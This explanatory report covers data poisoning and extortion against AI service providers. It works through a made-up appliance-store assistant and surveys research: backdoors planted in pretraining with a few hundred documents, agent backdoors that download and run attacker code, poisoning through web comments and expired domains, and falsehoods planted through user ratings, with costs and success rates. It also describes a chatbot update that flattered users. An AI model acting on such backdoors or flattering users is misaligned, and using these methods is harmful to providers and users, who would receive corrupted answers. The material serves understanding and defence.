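# Data Poisoning and Extortion Against AI Service Providers

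## How false data reaches an AI service, and what extortion adds

Data poisoning is the deliberate placing of false or harmful data where an artificial intelligence (AI) system will learn from it or look it up. The usual victim is a provider, a company that runs an AI service for other people or firms. Providers take in data from web pages, customers, documents and suppliers, and they cannot vet everyone who writes it. A person who slips in a false item can change the answers that every user gets, or demand money not to. Researchers have demonstrated many kinds of poisoning in experiments, and attackers have tried a few on working products. Extortion is a far older crime, and whether criminals could combine it with poisoning is a separate question from how often they have.

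### Where data enters

In an invented example, a provider runs an assistant that answers questions from customers of a chain of appliance stores about returns, warranties and error codes. The assistant uses a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The predictions depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the predictions fit a body of example text.

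Pretraining, the first and largest round of training, uses text from all over the internet. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nobody reads that much text before training starts. Anyone who can publish a page that the developer collects can add false data, and so can anyone who buys a web domain that a public dataset still lists as a source. The false data's influence lasts as long as the model unless the developer retrains, either from scratch or from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that predates the bad data, or adjusts the weights in a way that only approximates removal. The appliance stores' provider can probably do neither, because it most likely rents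 or downloads its base model from another company.

Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a small, chosen set of examples. For the assistant, these might be sample answers from support staff plus several thousand old customer conversations. Employees and contractors can therefore write to the set, and so can any customer whose conversation ends up in it. The effect of a false example stays in the weights until the provider fine-tunes again from a clean copy of the base model. Fine-tuning also does not reliably remove the effects of false data from earlier training. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning by later users failed to remove a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular signal.

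The assistant displays a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. Providers can use these ratings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the assistant's weights toward answers that the second model scores highly. Anyone with an account can rate answers, and one person may hold many accounts. A false rating does not affect the weights until the provider trains on it, so the provider has time to discard it. After training, its effect is mixed with the effects of everyone else's ratings.

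Return policies change too often for the provider to retrain a model each time, so the assistant relies on retrieval, in which software looks up documents relevant to each question and gives them to the model to answer from. The software searches a vector index, which stores each passage as a list of numbers so that passages close in meaning to the question are easy to find. Store staff and the manufacturers who supply manuals can add to the index, and if the provider has included a customer forum, anyone who posts there can too. A false passage takes effect without any training as soon as the index includes it, and it lasts until someone removes it from the index. Deleting the original forum post may not be enough, since the index keeps its own copy until the next refresh.

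That leaves live input, which anyone can send. It includes a user's question, a photo of a receipt, and the combined traffic of thousands of customers. Most of it has no effect after the conversation ends unless the provider saves it, and providers have good reason to, because conversations are useful data for fine-tuning the next version. A falsehood saved this way can then last for the life of a model without further effort from the attacker. Corrupt input is the wider term for any false or disruptive data fed to a running system, including fake reviews, ratings and traffic as well as poisoned documents.

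### What the attacker is trying to do

An integrity attack makes a system give wrong answers while it appears to work. If a false passage gives the return period as seven days when it is thirty, the assistant still answers promptly, but some customers keep broken dishwashers they could have returned. An availability attack makes the system useless or slow, or makes it refuse to answer. Some availability attacks need no access to the data, because the attacker only sends queries that take the model an unusual amount of computing time.

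Poisoning that degrades a whole model is much easier for a provider to notice than targeted poisoning, which changes the output on a few chosen inputs. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the damage to a whole model usually shows up in ordinary performance figures. They call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against."

Prompt injection can arrive through the same documents, but the attacker hides an instruction in the input, and the model follows it. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive data and instructions through a single channel, with no firm separation between them. A forum post that gives the wrong return period is an example of poisoning. Hiding an instruction in a post to send every customer to a certain website is prompt injection, and the same post can do both.

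In ordinary hacking, someone steals a password, gets into the provider's servers and changes files. Poisoning requires no break-in, because the attacker can use a rating button or a forum that the provider deliberately opened to the public. An intruder may also plant false data, in which case the incident is both hacking and poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the attack exploits the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. They also reserve the word "poisoning" for the training stage, and class tampering with looked-up documents as control over a system's resources. The broader definition at the start covers tampering with either training data or looked-up documents, since both leave the provider with much the same problem, a service that repeats something false written by someone outside the company.

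### Spam filters and Tay

The early evidence comes from spam filters, which learn from mail that spammers themselves write. By 2004 most of the popular filters used some form of naive Bayes classifier, a program that counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail and combines the results into a score. For a single word, let *s* be the share of spam messages that contain it, *g* the share of legitimate messages that contain it, and *p* the share of all mail that is spam. The chance that a message with that word in it is spam is then

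ps / (ps + (1 − p)g)

Suppose half of all mail is spam, and the word "meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 20% of legitimate messages. The formula gives a message containing "meeting" about a 5% chance of being spam, so the word is evidence that the message is legitimate. If spammers add "meeting" to their mail until it appears in 20% of spam as well, that chance rises to 50% and the word no longer helps the filter separate spam from legitimate mail.

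Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tried this on a public collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. They padded each spam message with 102 words picked at random from the 1,000 most common in English. Precision, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. In a version of the filter that discarded uninformative words, it fell from 94.5% to 84.5%. Both versions still caught all the spam, but after the attack about a third of the messages the simpler filter marked as spam were legitimate.

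Stern and colleagues did not consider this an immediate danger. All the most active spammers would have had to cooperate, even though any one of them could get more mail delivered by dropping out. Filters that had already learned from plenty of clean mail would also have shifted slowly.

Histories of the subject tend to omit this experiment. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, but the spam papers it credits concern evasion, in which the attacker rewords a message to get it past the filter, rather than poisoning, which changes the filter itself. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, in work on software that generates signatures for computer worms, two years after Stern and colleagues poisoned their filter.

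People with products to sell disagreed about whether poisoning worked outside the laboratory. John Graham-Cumming wrote in Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) that two vendors of non-Bayesian filters said it worked, while the people behind two Bayesian filters said it did not. Graham-Cumming had presented two attacks of his own at a 2004 conference at MIT. One failed, and the other worked but was impractical.

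In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues reported a stronger laboratory result in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, which describes an attack on SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organization regularly retrains its filter, perhaps every week, on the mail it receives, so anyone who can email the organization can add messages to its training set. With 101 messages full of dictionary words, about 1% of a training set of 10,000, they made the filter classify so much legitimate mail as "spam" or "unsure" that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, the attack mail contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined.

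Nelson and colleagues also tested a narrower attack that blocks one specific message. Their example is a contractor who sends the victim spam containing the names of a rival's company, products and employees, so that the filter blocks the rival's bid. When the attacker sent 300 emails and correctly guessed only 30% of the words in the target message, the filter classified 60% of the targets differently. They class this as an availability attack because legitimate mail goes missing. From the victim's perspective, though, it is closer to an integrity attack, because a filter that loses a single bid appears to be working normally.

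Four years after helping to describe such an attack, Mason (2008) wrote in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, that he had not seen spammers use one. Vassilev and colleagues, however, record several large campaigns around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter and get other malicious mail past it. They also list an incident at VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, in which someone submitted many near-copies of a ransomware program so that the service would misclassify that ransomware family.

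The best-known case is Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016. It posted offensive tweets after users fed it offensive material, and Microsoft took it down in less than 24 hours. The company's head of research had apologized by March 25 (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Vassilev and colleagues give Tay as their first example of real-world poisoning, on the grounds that the bot updated itself from its conversations. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) treats it the same way and adds a Chinese and a Korean chatbot as similar cases. But users could also tell Tay to repeat their words, and the technology site Neowin reported that some of the hateful tweets were produced this way. Since a bot can repeat a sentence without learning it, Tay is good evidence that strangers will quickly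 abuse an open input, but weaker evidence that they altered what the model had learned.

### What makes it extortion

The attackers in the Gmail campaigns wanted their mail delivered, whereas an extortionist wants the victim to pay to stop or prevent some harm. In some jurisdictions, the threat alone counts as extortion, even if nobody pays. An extortion attempt has four parts: a harm the attacker can cause, evidence that they can cause it, a demand with a deadline, and a promise to stop.

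Suppose the support assistant's provider receives an email on a Monday. The sender claims to have planted false warranty terms among the documents the assistant looks up, and points to a question the assistant now answers incorrectly. The sender demands $50,000 in cryptocurrency by Friday, and offers in return to plant nothing more and to identify the false pages.

A wrong answer doesn't by itself prove that the sender of an extortion demand poisoned the data, because language models also make mistakes without interference. The provider has to trace the answer to a planted passage before it knows that the sender did anything. It can do this for looked-up documents if the system logs the passages it used. A claim to have poisoned the pretraining text is much harder to test. Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus may be very difficult, which helps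 a bluffer at least as much as a real attacker. Fake traffic is the easiest threat to prove, because the sender can announce a ten-minute flood and then deliver it. The deadline adds to the pressure by leaving too little time for a proper investigation.

The value of an extortionist's promise to stop depends on where the false data went. A service flooded with fake traffic recovers once the traffic stops, but if false data has already shaped a model's weights, the provider would still have to retrain the model after paying. Nor can the provider take the extortionist to court for breaking the agreement and demanding money again the next month.

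Corrupt-input extortion means demanding money to stop sending corrupt input or not to start. It differs from a ransom demand made after an attacker has broken into the victim's systems and copied, locked or altered files. The phrase is a descriptive label rather than an established term, so searching court records or security reports for it will miss cases that fit.

Extortionists often threaten one party and misuse another's system. For example, an extortionist could write to a dishwasher manufacturer and threaten to plant false reports of its machines catching fire in sources that a provider's AI assistant uses. The manufacturer has a reason to pay because it would lose sales. The provider has the documents and logs and can delete the false reports, but it may never hear about the demand. Similarly, an extortionist could threaten a restaurant with fake reviews on a platform that another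 company runs.

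## False data in training sets

A false web page can affect a language model only after a developer's software has collected the page, cleaned it and trained the model on it. The person who publishes the page doesn't control those steps. Experiments since 2025 have shown that training on a few hundred documents can be enough to change a model, but that most planted text doesn't reach training.

### From a web page to a model's answers

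Suppose someone publishes a page falsely claiming that a certain brand of dishwasher catches fire. For the page to reach a training set, a crawler (a program that follows links and saves copies of pages) has to find it. Many developers start from the copies in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Extraction software then removes menus, advertisements and layout code to leave plain text, and filters discard text that is repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. Pretraining on the remaining text produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not at following instructions. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning and learning from ratings, turns the base model into an assistant or an agent.

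The appliance stores' provider gets the model only at this point. The claim about dishwashers can mislead the stores' customers only if it has survived post-training and someone asks a question that brings it up.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Researchers usually describe poisoning as two optimization problems, one inside the other. Let D be the clean training data, P the documents that the attacker adds, and θ the model's weights. The training loss L(θ; D ∪ P) measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts the combined data. The attacker's score A(θ) measures how far that model does what the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is then to

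choose P to maximize A(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimizes L(θ; D ∪ P)

The developer looks for the weights that best fit all the data, unaware that some of it is false. The attacker, who never changes the weights directly, chooses the false data so that the best fit is also the model the attacker wants.

Different attacks use different scores. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) deals with a simple yes-or-no classifier and uses the classifier's error on clean data as the score. The dictionary-word attack on SpamBayes had much the same aim. For a backdoor, the score is high when the model misbehaves only in the presence of a chosen signal, called the trigger.

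An exact solution is hard to find because P affects the score only through training. Each change to P changes θ*, so the attacker would have to retrain the model to see whether the change helped. According to *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025), this difficulty has made heuristics (shortcuts that find good poison rather than the best) attractive. With a large language model, a single trial could require a full pretraining run, and an outsider doesn't have D. In the language model experiments below, the researchers wrote documents to a recipe, trained models on them and measured the effect, so a better recipe might be more effective.

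An attacker who only wants to make a model worse faces a problem of proportion. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained matched pairs of models, one on clean text and one with a share ε of its text corrupted. They compared the models' perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model: a value of 50 is roughly like guessing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed

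Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where C and *a* varied with the model's size and how long it had trained. Halder and colleagues proved that if the loss changes smoothly with ε, *a* should generally be 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The values they measured were not whole numbers. They suggest that this comes from rare but informative examples in the data, which in their theory push *a* below 2 and make small doses more harmful than the square law implies. In either case the damage depends on the poisoned share, so an attacker who wants to spoil a larger dataset has to supply more text.

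### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get data into a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do it.

One attack exploits the way large image datasets are distributed. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, maintainers often publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the same address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million. They bought some expired domains, served only error messages, and logged more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. To test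 whether an attack could work with so few images, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time.

The other exploits the timing of Wikipedia snapshots, which developers who train on Wikipedia mostly use. Snapshots of the English edition start on the 1st and 20th of each month and copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can insert a falsehood shortly before the copying reaches an article. The falsehood stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from Wikipedia minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit records that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves and acknowledged that account bans and limits on editing speed would probably keep a real attacker well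 below that figure.

They also searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain trick, and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. After their warning, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed. Checking hashes stops this attack, but it also rejects images with harmless changes. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest.

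### 250 documents

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and datasets grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and repeated every combination three times, producing 72 models.

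Souly and colleagues tried to make models write normally until a trigger phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To measure the effect, they gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. They regarded a rise of more than 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

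The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens normally used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model.

Part of the reason may be that larger models learn more from each example. That can't be the whole explanation, because halving or doubling the clean text for a model of fixed size also made little difference. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it probably does little to change what the model writes after the trigger.

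If an attacker had to supply 0.1% of the training data, poisoning the 13-billion-weight model would take about 155,000 documents of this length, and poisoning a dataset of 11 trillion tokens would take about 6.5 million. The size of a dataset would then be a good defense. If the number of documents required stays near 250, a larger dataset is no harder to poison and may be easier, since it draws on more sites where an attacker can publish.

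The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pointed out a weakness in that argument in its own account of the work. Attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into the training data, and someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer. The constant number is therefore most useful to an attacker who can place many short documents but has little control over which ones a developer collects.

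Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more to providers that adapt a model someone else built. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when the input contained a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They got similar results training Llama 3.1, a downloadable model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In these experiments, however, the attacker wrote both the questions and the answers. A contractor who drafts sample answers for the appliance stores' assistant could do the same, but a customer whose old conversations end up in the training set writes only the customer's side of them.

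Later training on clean data weakened these backdoors. In the pretraining experiments on language switching, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly as the model trained on more clean text. Simulated safety training, which taught the model to answer German questions in English, cut the rate almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. But those examples targeted the behavior that the researchers had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't write examples aimed at it.

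Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 documents could harm the largest commercial models, which are far bigger than 13 billion weights. They also did not show that a poisoned document could get through a real crawler and filter, or test whether the gibberish backdoor survives realistic post-training. Anthropic adds that earlier work found more complex behaviors, such as writing insecure code, harder to implant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says their result makes poisoning through the data pipeline more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to leak private data.

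### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker who doesn't own a popular website can still write on one, in the comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many comments would reach a training set. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(text survives filtering)

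The second and third rates each count only text that survived the previous step. Graf and colleagues estimated the first rate by looking for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive. For the other two, they replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering software behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training dataset. The last column below applies their rates to a million pages.

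| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters (length, repetition, blocked sites) | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Only 5.5% of the pages that reach the filters pass all of them. The overall rate is 0.13%, which is small but still higher than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, the filters still passed only 7.2% of pages, so the planted comments were not the reason most pages failed. These filters judge whole pages and look for poor quality, so the rates don't measure how well filters catch deliberately planted text.

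If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. Most of those pages have no comment section, however, and the attacker can skip them. On pages that do have one, about 4% of comments survive, so roughly 6,300 comments would be enough, a number that automated software could post.

Even so, I don't think this shows what the Souly attack would cost. Only about 23% of the pages with comments allowed posting without an account, and a saved copy of a page doesn't show whether a moderator or a spam blocker would have stopped the comment. The planted comments also contained readable sentences rather than gibberish, and were much shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents, which averaged 1,680 tokens.

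Some developers now use another model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes planted gibberish more often than readable claims. Graf and colleagues tested four kinds of planted text. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. The trigger phrase for a planted jailbreak, which makes a model drop its safety rules, survived in 6.7%.

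Graf and colleagues also tried advertisements, which look like an even easier way to buy space on other people's pages. They found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages. Most slots were empty placeholders, because a browser fetches the advertisement only when someone opens the page. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared in isolated frames whose text the crawler couldn't read.

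To test how surviving comments affect a model, the researchers pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data containing text that favored one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to an answer favoring the promoted company. For the largest model, this rose from 52.5% without poison to 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, and to 71.5% at 0.1%. Most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning (fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests). The poisoned models then scored 53.6% and 54.0%, against 51.3% for the clean one. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

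Even the lowest dose was large in practice. For the 1.3-billion-weight model, 0.001% of the training text is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length that Graf and colleagues planted. If 4% of comments survive, the attacker would have to post about 250,000 to shift the finished model by two percentage points. A company might notice a campaign of that size long before it affected any model.

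### Backdoors in agents

False data on the open web is a risk to providers because post-training does not always remove what that data taught a base model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports one such case in agents that carry out requests by running commands on a user's computer. The hidden behavior was to download a program from an address the attacker controls and run it. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

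Researchers pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. All later training used clean data. They fine-tuned the models on command-line tasks and general instructions, then trained them on pairs of better and worse answers to make them safer, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which software checked whether the models' commands worked.

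Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned documents. Some were transcripts of an assistant responding to the trigger with the harmful command. Others stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact, in ordinary-looking technical notes, forum answers and change logs. A language model wrote these on thousands of topics so that the connection would carry over to new situations. They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which an employee of that company might type in a normal request.

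The documents that stated the connection as a fact worked far better. These are their success rates after all post-training, averaged over three runs:

| Model size (weights) | File path: at least once in 32 tries | File path: single try | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
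| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's headline figure of about 92% is the share of requests for which the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 tries. That measure is reasonable for an attacker who can wait for many users to make similar requests. For one user making one request, the chance of getting the harmful command was about half. With transcripts instead of factual statements, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 3.2% in 32 tries with the file path and about zero with the rare string.

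The file paths in the tests did not appear in the poison, so the models had learned a general pattern rather than memorized specific paths. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. On standard benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%. On command-line requests without a trigger, the finished agents issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of tries. Since neither the poison nor the file path looks unusual, Hu and colleagues think checking an agent's commands before they run is more practical than relying on clean data.

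Their backdoor grew stronger with model size, but the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models after instruction tuning. The two studies planted different behaviors and trained their models differently, so neither shows how size affects poisoning in general. The form of the poison may explain part of the difference. Graf and colleagues planted questions with answers, which resemble the transcripts that also worked poorly for Hu and colleagues. Ordinary chat training may overwrite a style of reply more easily than something the model has learned as a fact.

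The agent backdoor also needed far more than 250 documents. The 0.1% dose was about half a million. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command on 1.4% of requests in 32 tries. In five runs with 250 documents, across all three model sizes, the finished agents never issued it. These results don't settle whether the number of documents or their share of the data matters for this kind of behavior, because repeated runs varied widely. With the rare string at the full dose, three otherwise identical 4-billion-weight models scored between 3.8% and 20.0%. Hu and colleagues planted only a fixed command, in models much smaller than leading commercial ones. They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable but could not afford to test this.

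An extortionist can prove that a backdoor works, which is an advantage over other false training data. The extortionist could name the trigger in the demand, and the provider could test it within seconds. But the attacker would first have to wait for a developer to collect the poisoned documents, train on them and release the model, without knowing which model that would be or whether the backdoor had survived. Once the trigger was revealed, the provider would also know exactly what to block.

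## False signals from users after release

If a provider keeps training its model on what users do, an attacker needs only an ordinary account to poison it and may see the result the same day. The attacker doesn't have to get a web page past crawlers and filters. Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI agent called Composer, scores Composer's work by how users respond and trains it on the scores. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours.

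### From one rating to every user's answers

Suppose customers keep asking the appliance stores' assistant whether they can return an opened dishwasher. A language model picks its words partly at random, so some customers get a detailed answer, some a curt one and a few a wrong one. A small share of the customers press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The provider saves each rated answer with its question and rating. In the next training round, it adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely. It then replaces the old model for all customers, most of whom never rated anything.

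Some training methods use the ratings directly, without a second model to predict them. One is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all rated answers:

1 − σ(fβ(r − z))

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, z measures how far the new model has moved from the old one overall, and β is a constant the developer chooses. After a thumbs-up, training reduces the total by raising r, which makes the answer more likely. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true or who rated it.

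User ratings can change a widely used model even when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days later. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Before release, the model had generally done well in automated tests, and the users who tried it had liked it.

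Attackers have also misused feedback buttons, and more methodically than the Twitter users who abused Tay. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that spammers tried to skew Gmail's spam filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam." Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say whether any worked.

### One user's ratings

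Users can only rate what a model has already written, so an attacker who wants to plant a falsehood through ratings must first get the model to write it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one and repeat its choice. The attacker gives a thumbs-up when the model repeats the false one. The random choice matters because the attacker cannot reward a statement the model never produces, and rewarding one it always produces would change little. GPT-5 repeated the false statement 43% of the time, and two smaller models did so 47% and 68% of the time.

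The researchers tried to plant invented animals, false financial news (such as a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500) and a tendency to write code that skips a website's security check. Most experiments used Zephyr, a downloadable model with 7 billion weights, and 2,000 rated conversations, of which the attacker supplied 200. They then tested the model by asking it to choose between a true and a false option, without the instruction to pick at random.

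For the invented animals, the share of false choices rose from 5% to 51%, and to 65% when the attacker's messages also included the question later users would ask. For the false news, it rose from 34% to 80.7%, and it still reached 73% with 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a provider relying on such a test would not have noticed the attack.

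Real users rarely offer an assistant two answers to choose from. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions instead, the model gave the same answers about the animals and the news as before the attack, even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were false. With 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time. The coding attack was more effective. With only 200 false ratings, 60% of the programs the model wrote had the security flaw, although it chose the flawed code 53% of the time in the two-option test, close to chance. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model between two things it already does is easier than making it contradict what it has learned.

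The training method also mattered. With Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the attack on invented animals produced the false answer in about 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call these rates comparable to the KTO results, but they are far below 65%.

### Ratings on a commercial service

Hillel and colleagues ran these experiments without a live service. They assembled the attacker's conversations themselves, took the honest ratings from a public dataset, and trained directly on the combined set. Commercial providers often give thumbs-up data a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a production chat service, reports that models trained to predict thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct training signal. Users often skipped the rating when the assistant asked a useful clarifying question,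 and tended to give one while exchanging pleasantries at the end of a conversation. The service therefore uses the predictions only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers.

Honest ratings are a poor guide in other ways too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that when users praised a model, it was often for complying with their attempts to make it break its safety rules.

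Training a second model on the ratings probably makes it harder to plant invented facts. The second model can only score what the assistant writes, so a high score for describing the invented animal as real has no effect if the assistant never does so. However, assistants sometimes write insecure code unprompted, so the second model can reward it.

It is also unclear how well the attack would work among millions of ratings. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of false ratings mattered more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for documents, but they used at most 10,000 honest ratings. Their explanation is that honest ratings mostly concern other subjects and so don't cancel the false ones. But Jackson and colleagues describe Cursor's signal as so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress. A few hundred false reactions could easily be lost in that noise. Cursor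 also tests each version for a general decline in quality before release, though a single planted habit might not cause one.

### Limits on each account

Bursztein advises limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each further example less weight. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) calculates how many accounts an attacker would need under such a limit on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes. If an attack takes N votes and each account may cast at most m, the attacker needs N/m accounts, rounded up. In simulations, roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking, and *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reduced the number to hundreds. The site's operators knew of no real attempts.

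The same formula applies to ratings. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 honest users who each rate ten answers per training round, for a million ratings. Nobody knows how many false ratings an attack on such a service would need, so the table extrapolates in two ways from the test with 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones. The middle column shows the result if 100 false ratings are always enough, and the last column shows the result if the attacker needs one false rating for every 100 honest ratings that the provider counts.

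| Ratings counted per account | Fake accounts if 100 ratings are enough | Fake accounts if the share matters |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 1 |
| At most 100 | 1 | 100 |
| At most 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Only 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

Cutting the limit from ten to one does not change the last column, because it also discards nine-tenths of the honest ratings. The attacker then needs only 1,000 false ratings instead of 10,000, but has to use a separate account for each. If what matters is the share of ratings that are false, a limit below the number honest users normally give discards useful data without adding protection.

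Fake accounts are cheap. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, verifying one by text message cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025, so a thousand would cost about $260 or $4,930. The true cost could be several times higher, because the researchers' attempts to verify fake US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor, though over 90% with another. Even so, the price would not deter someone hoping to extort $50,000.

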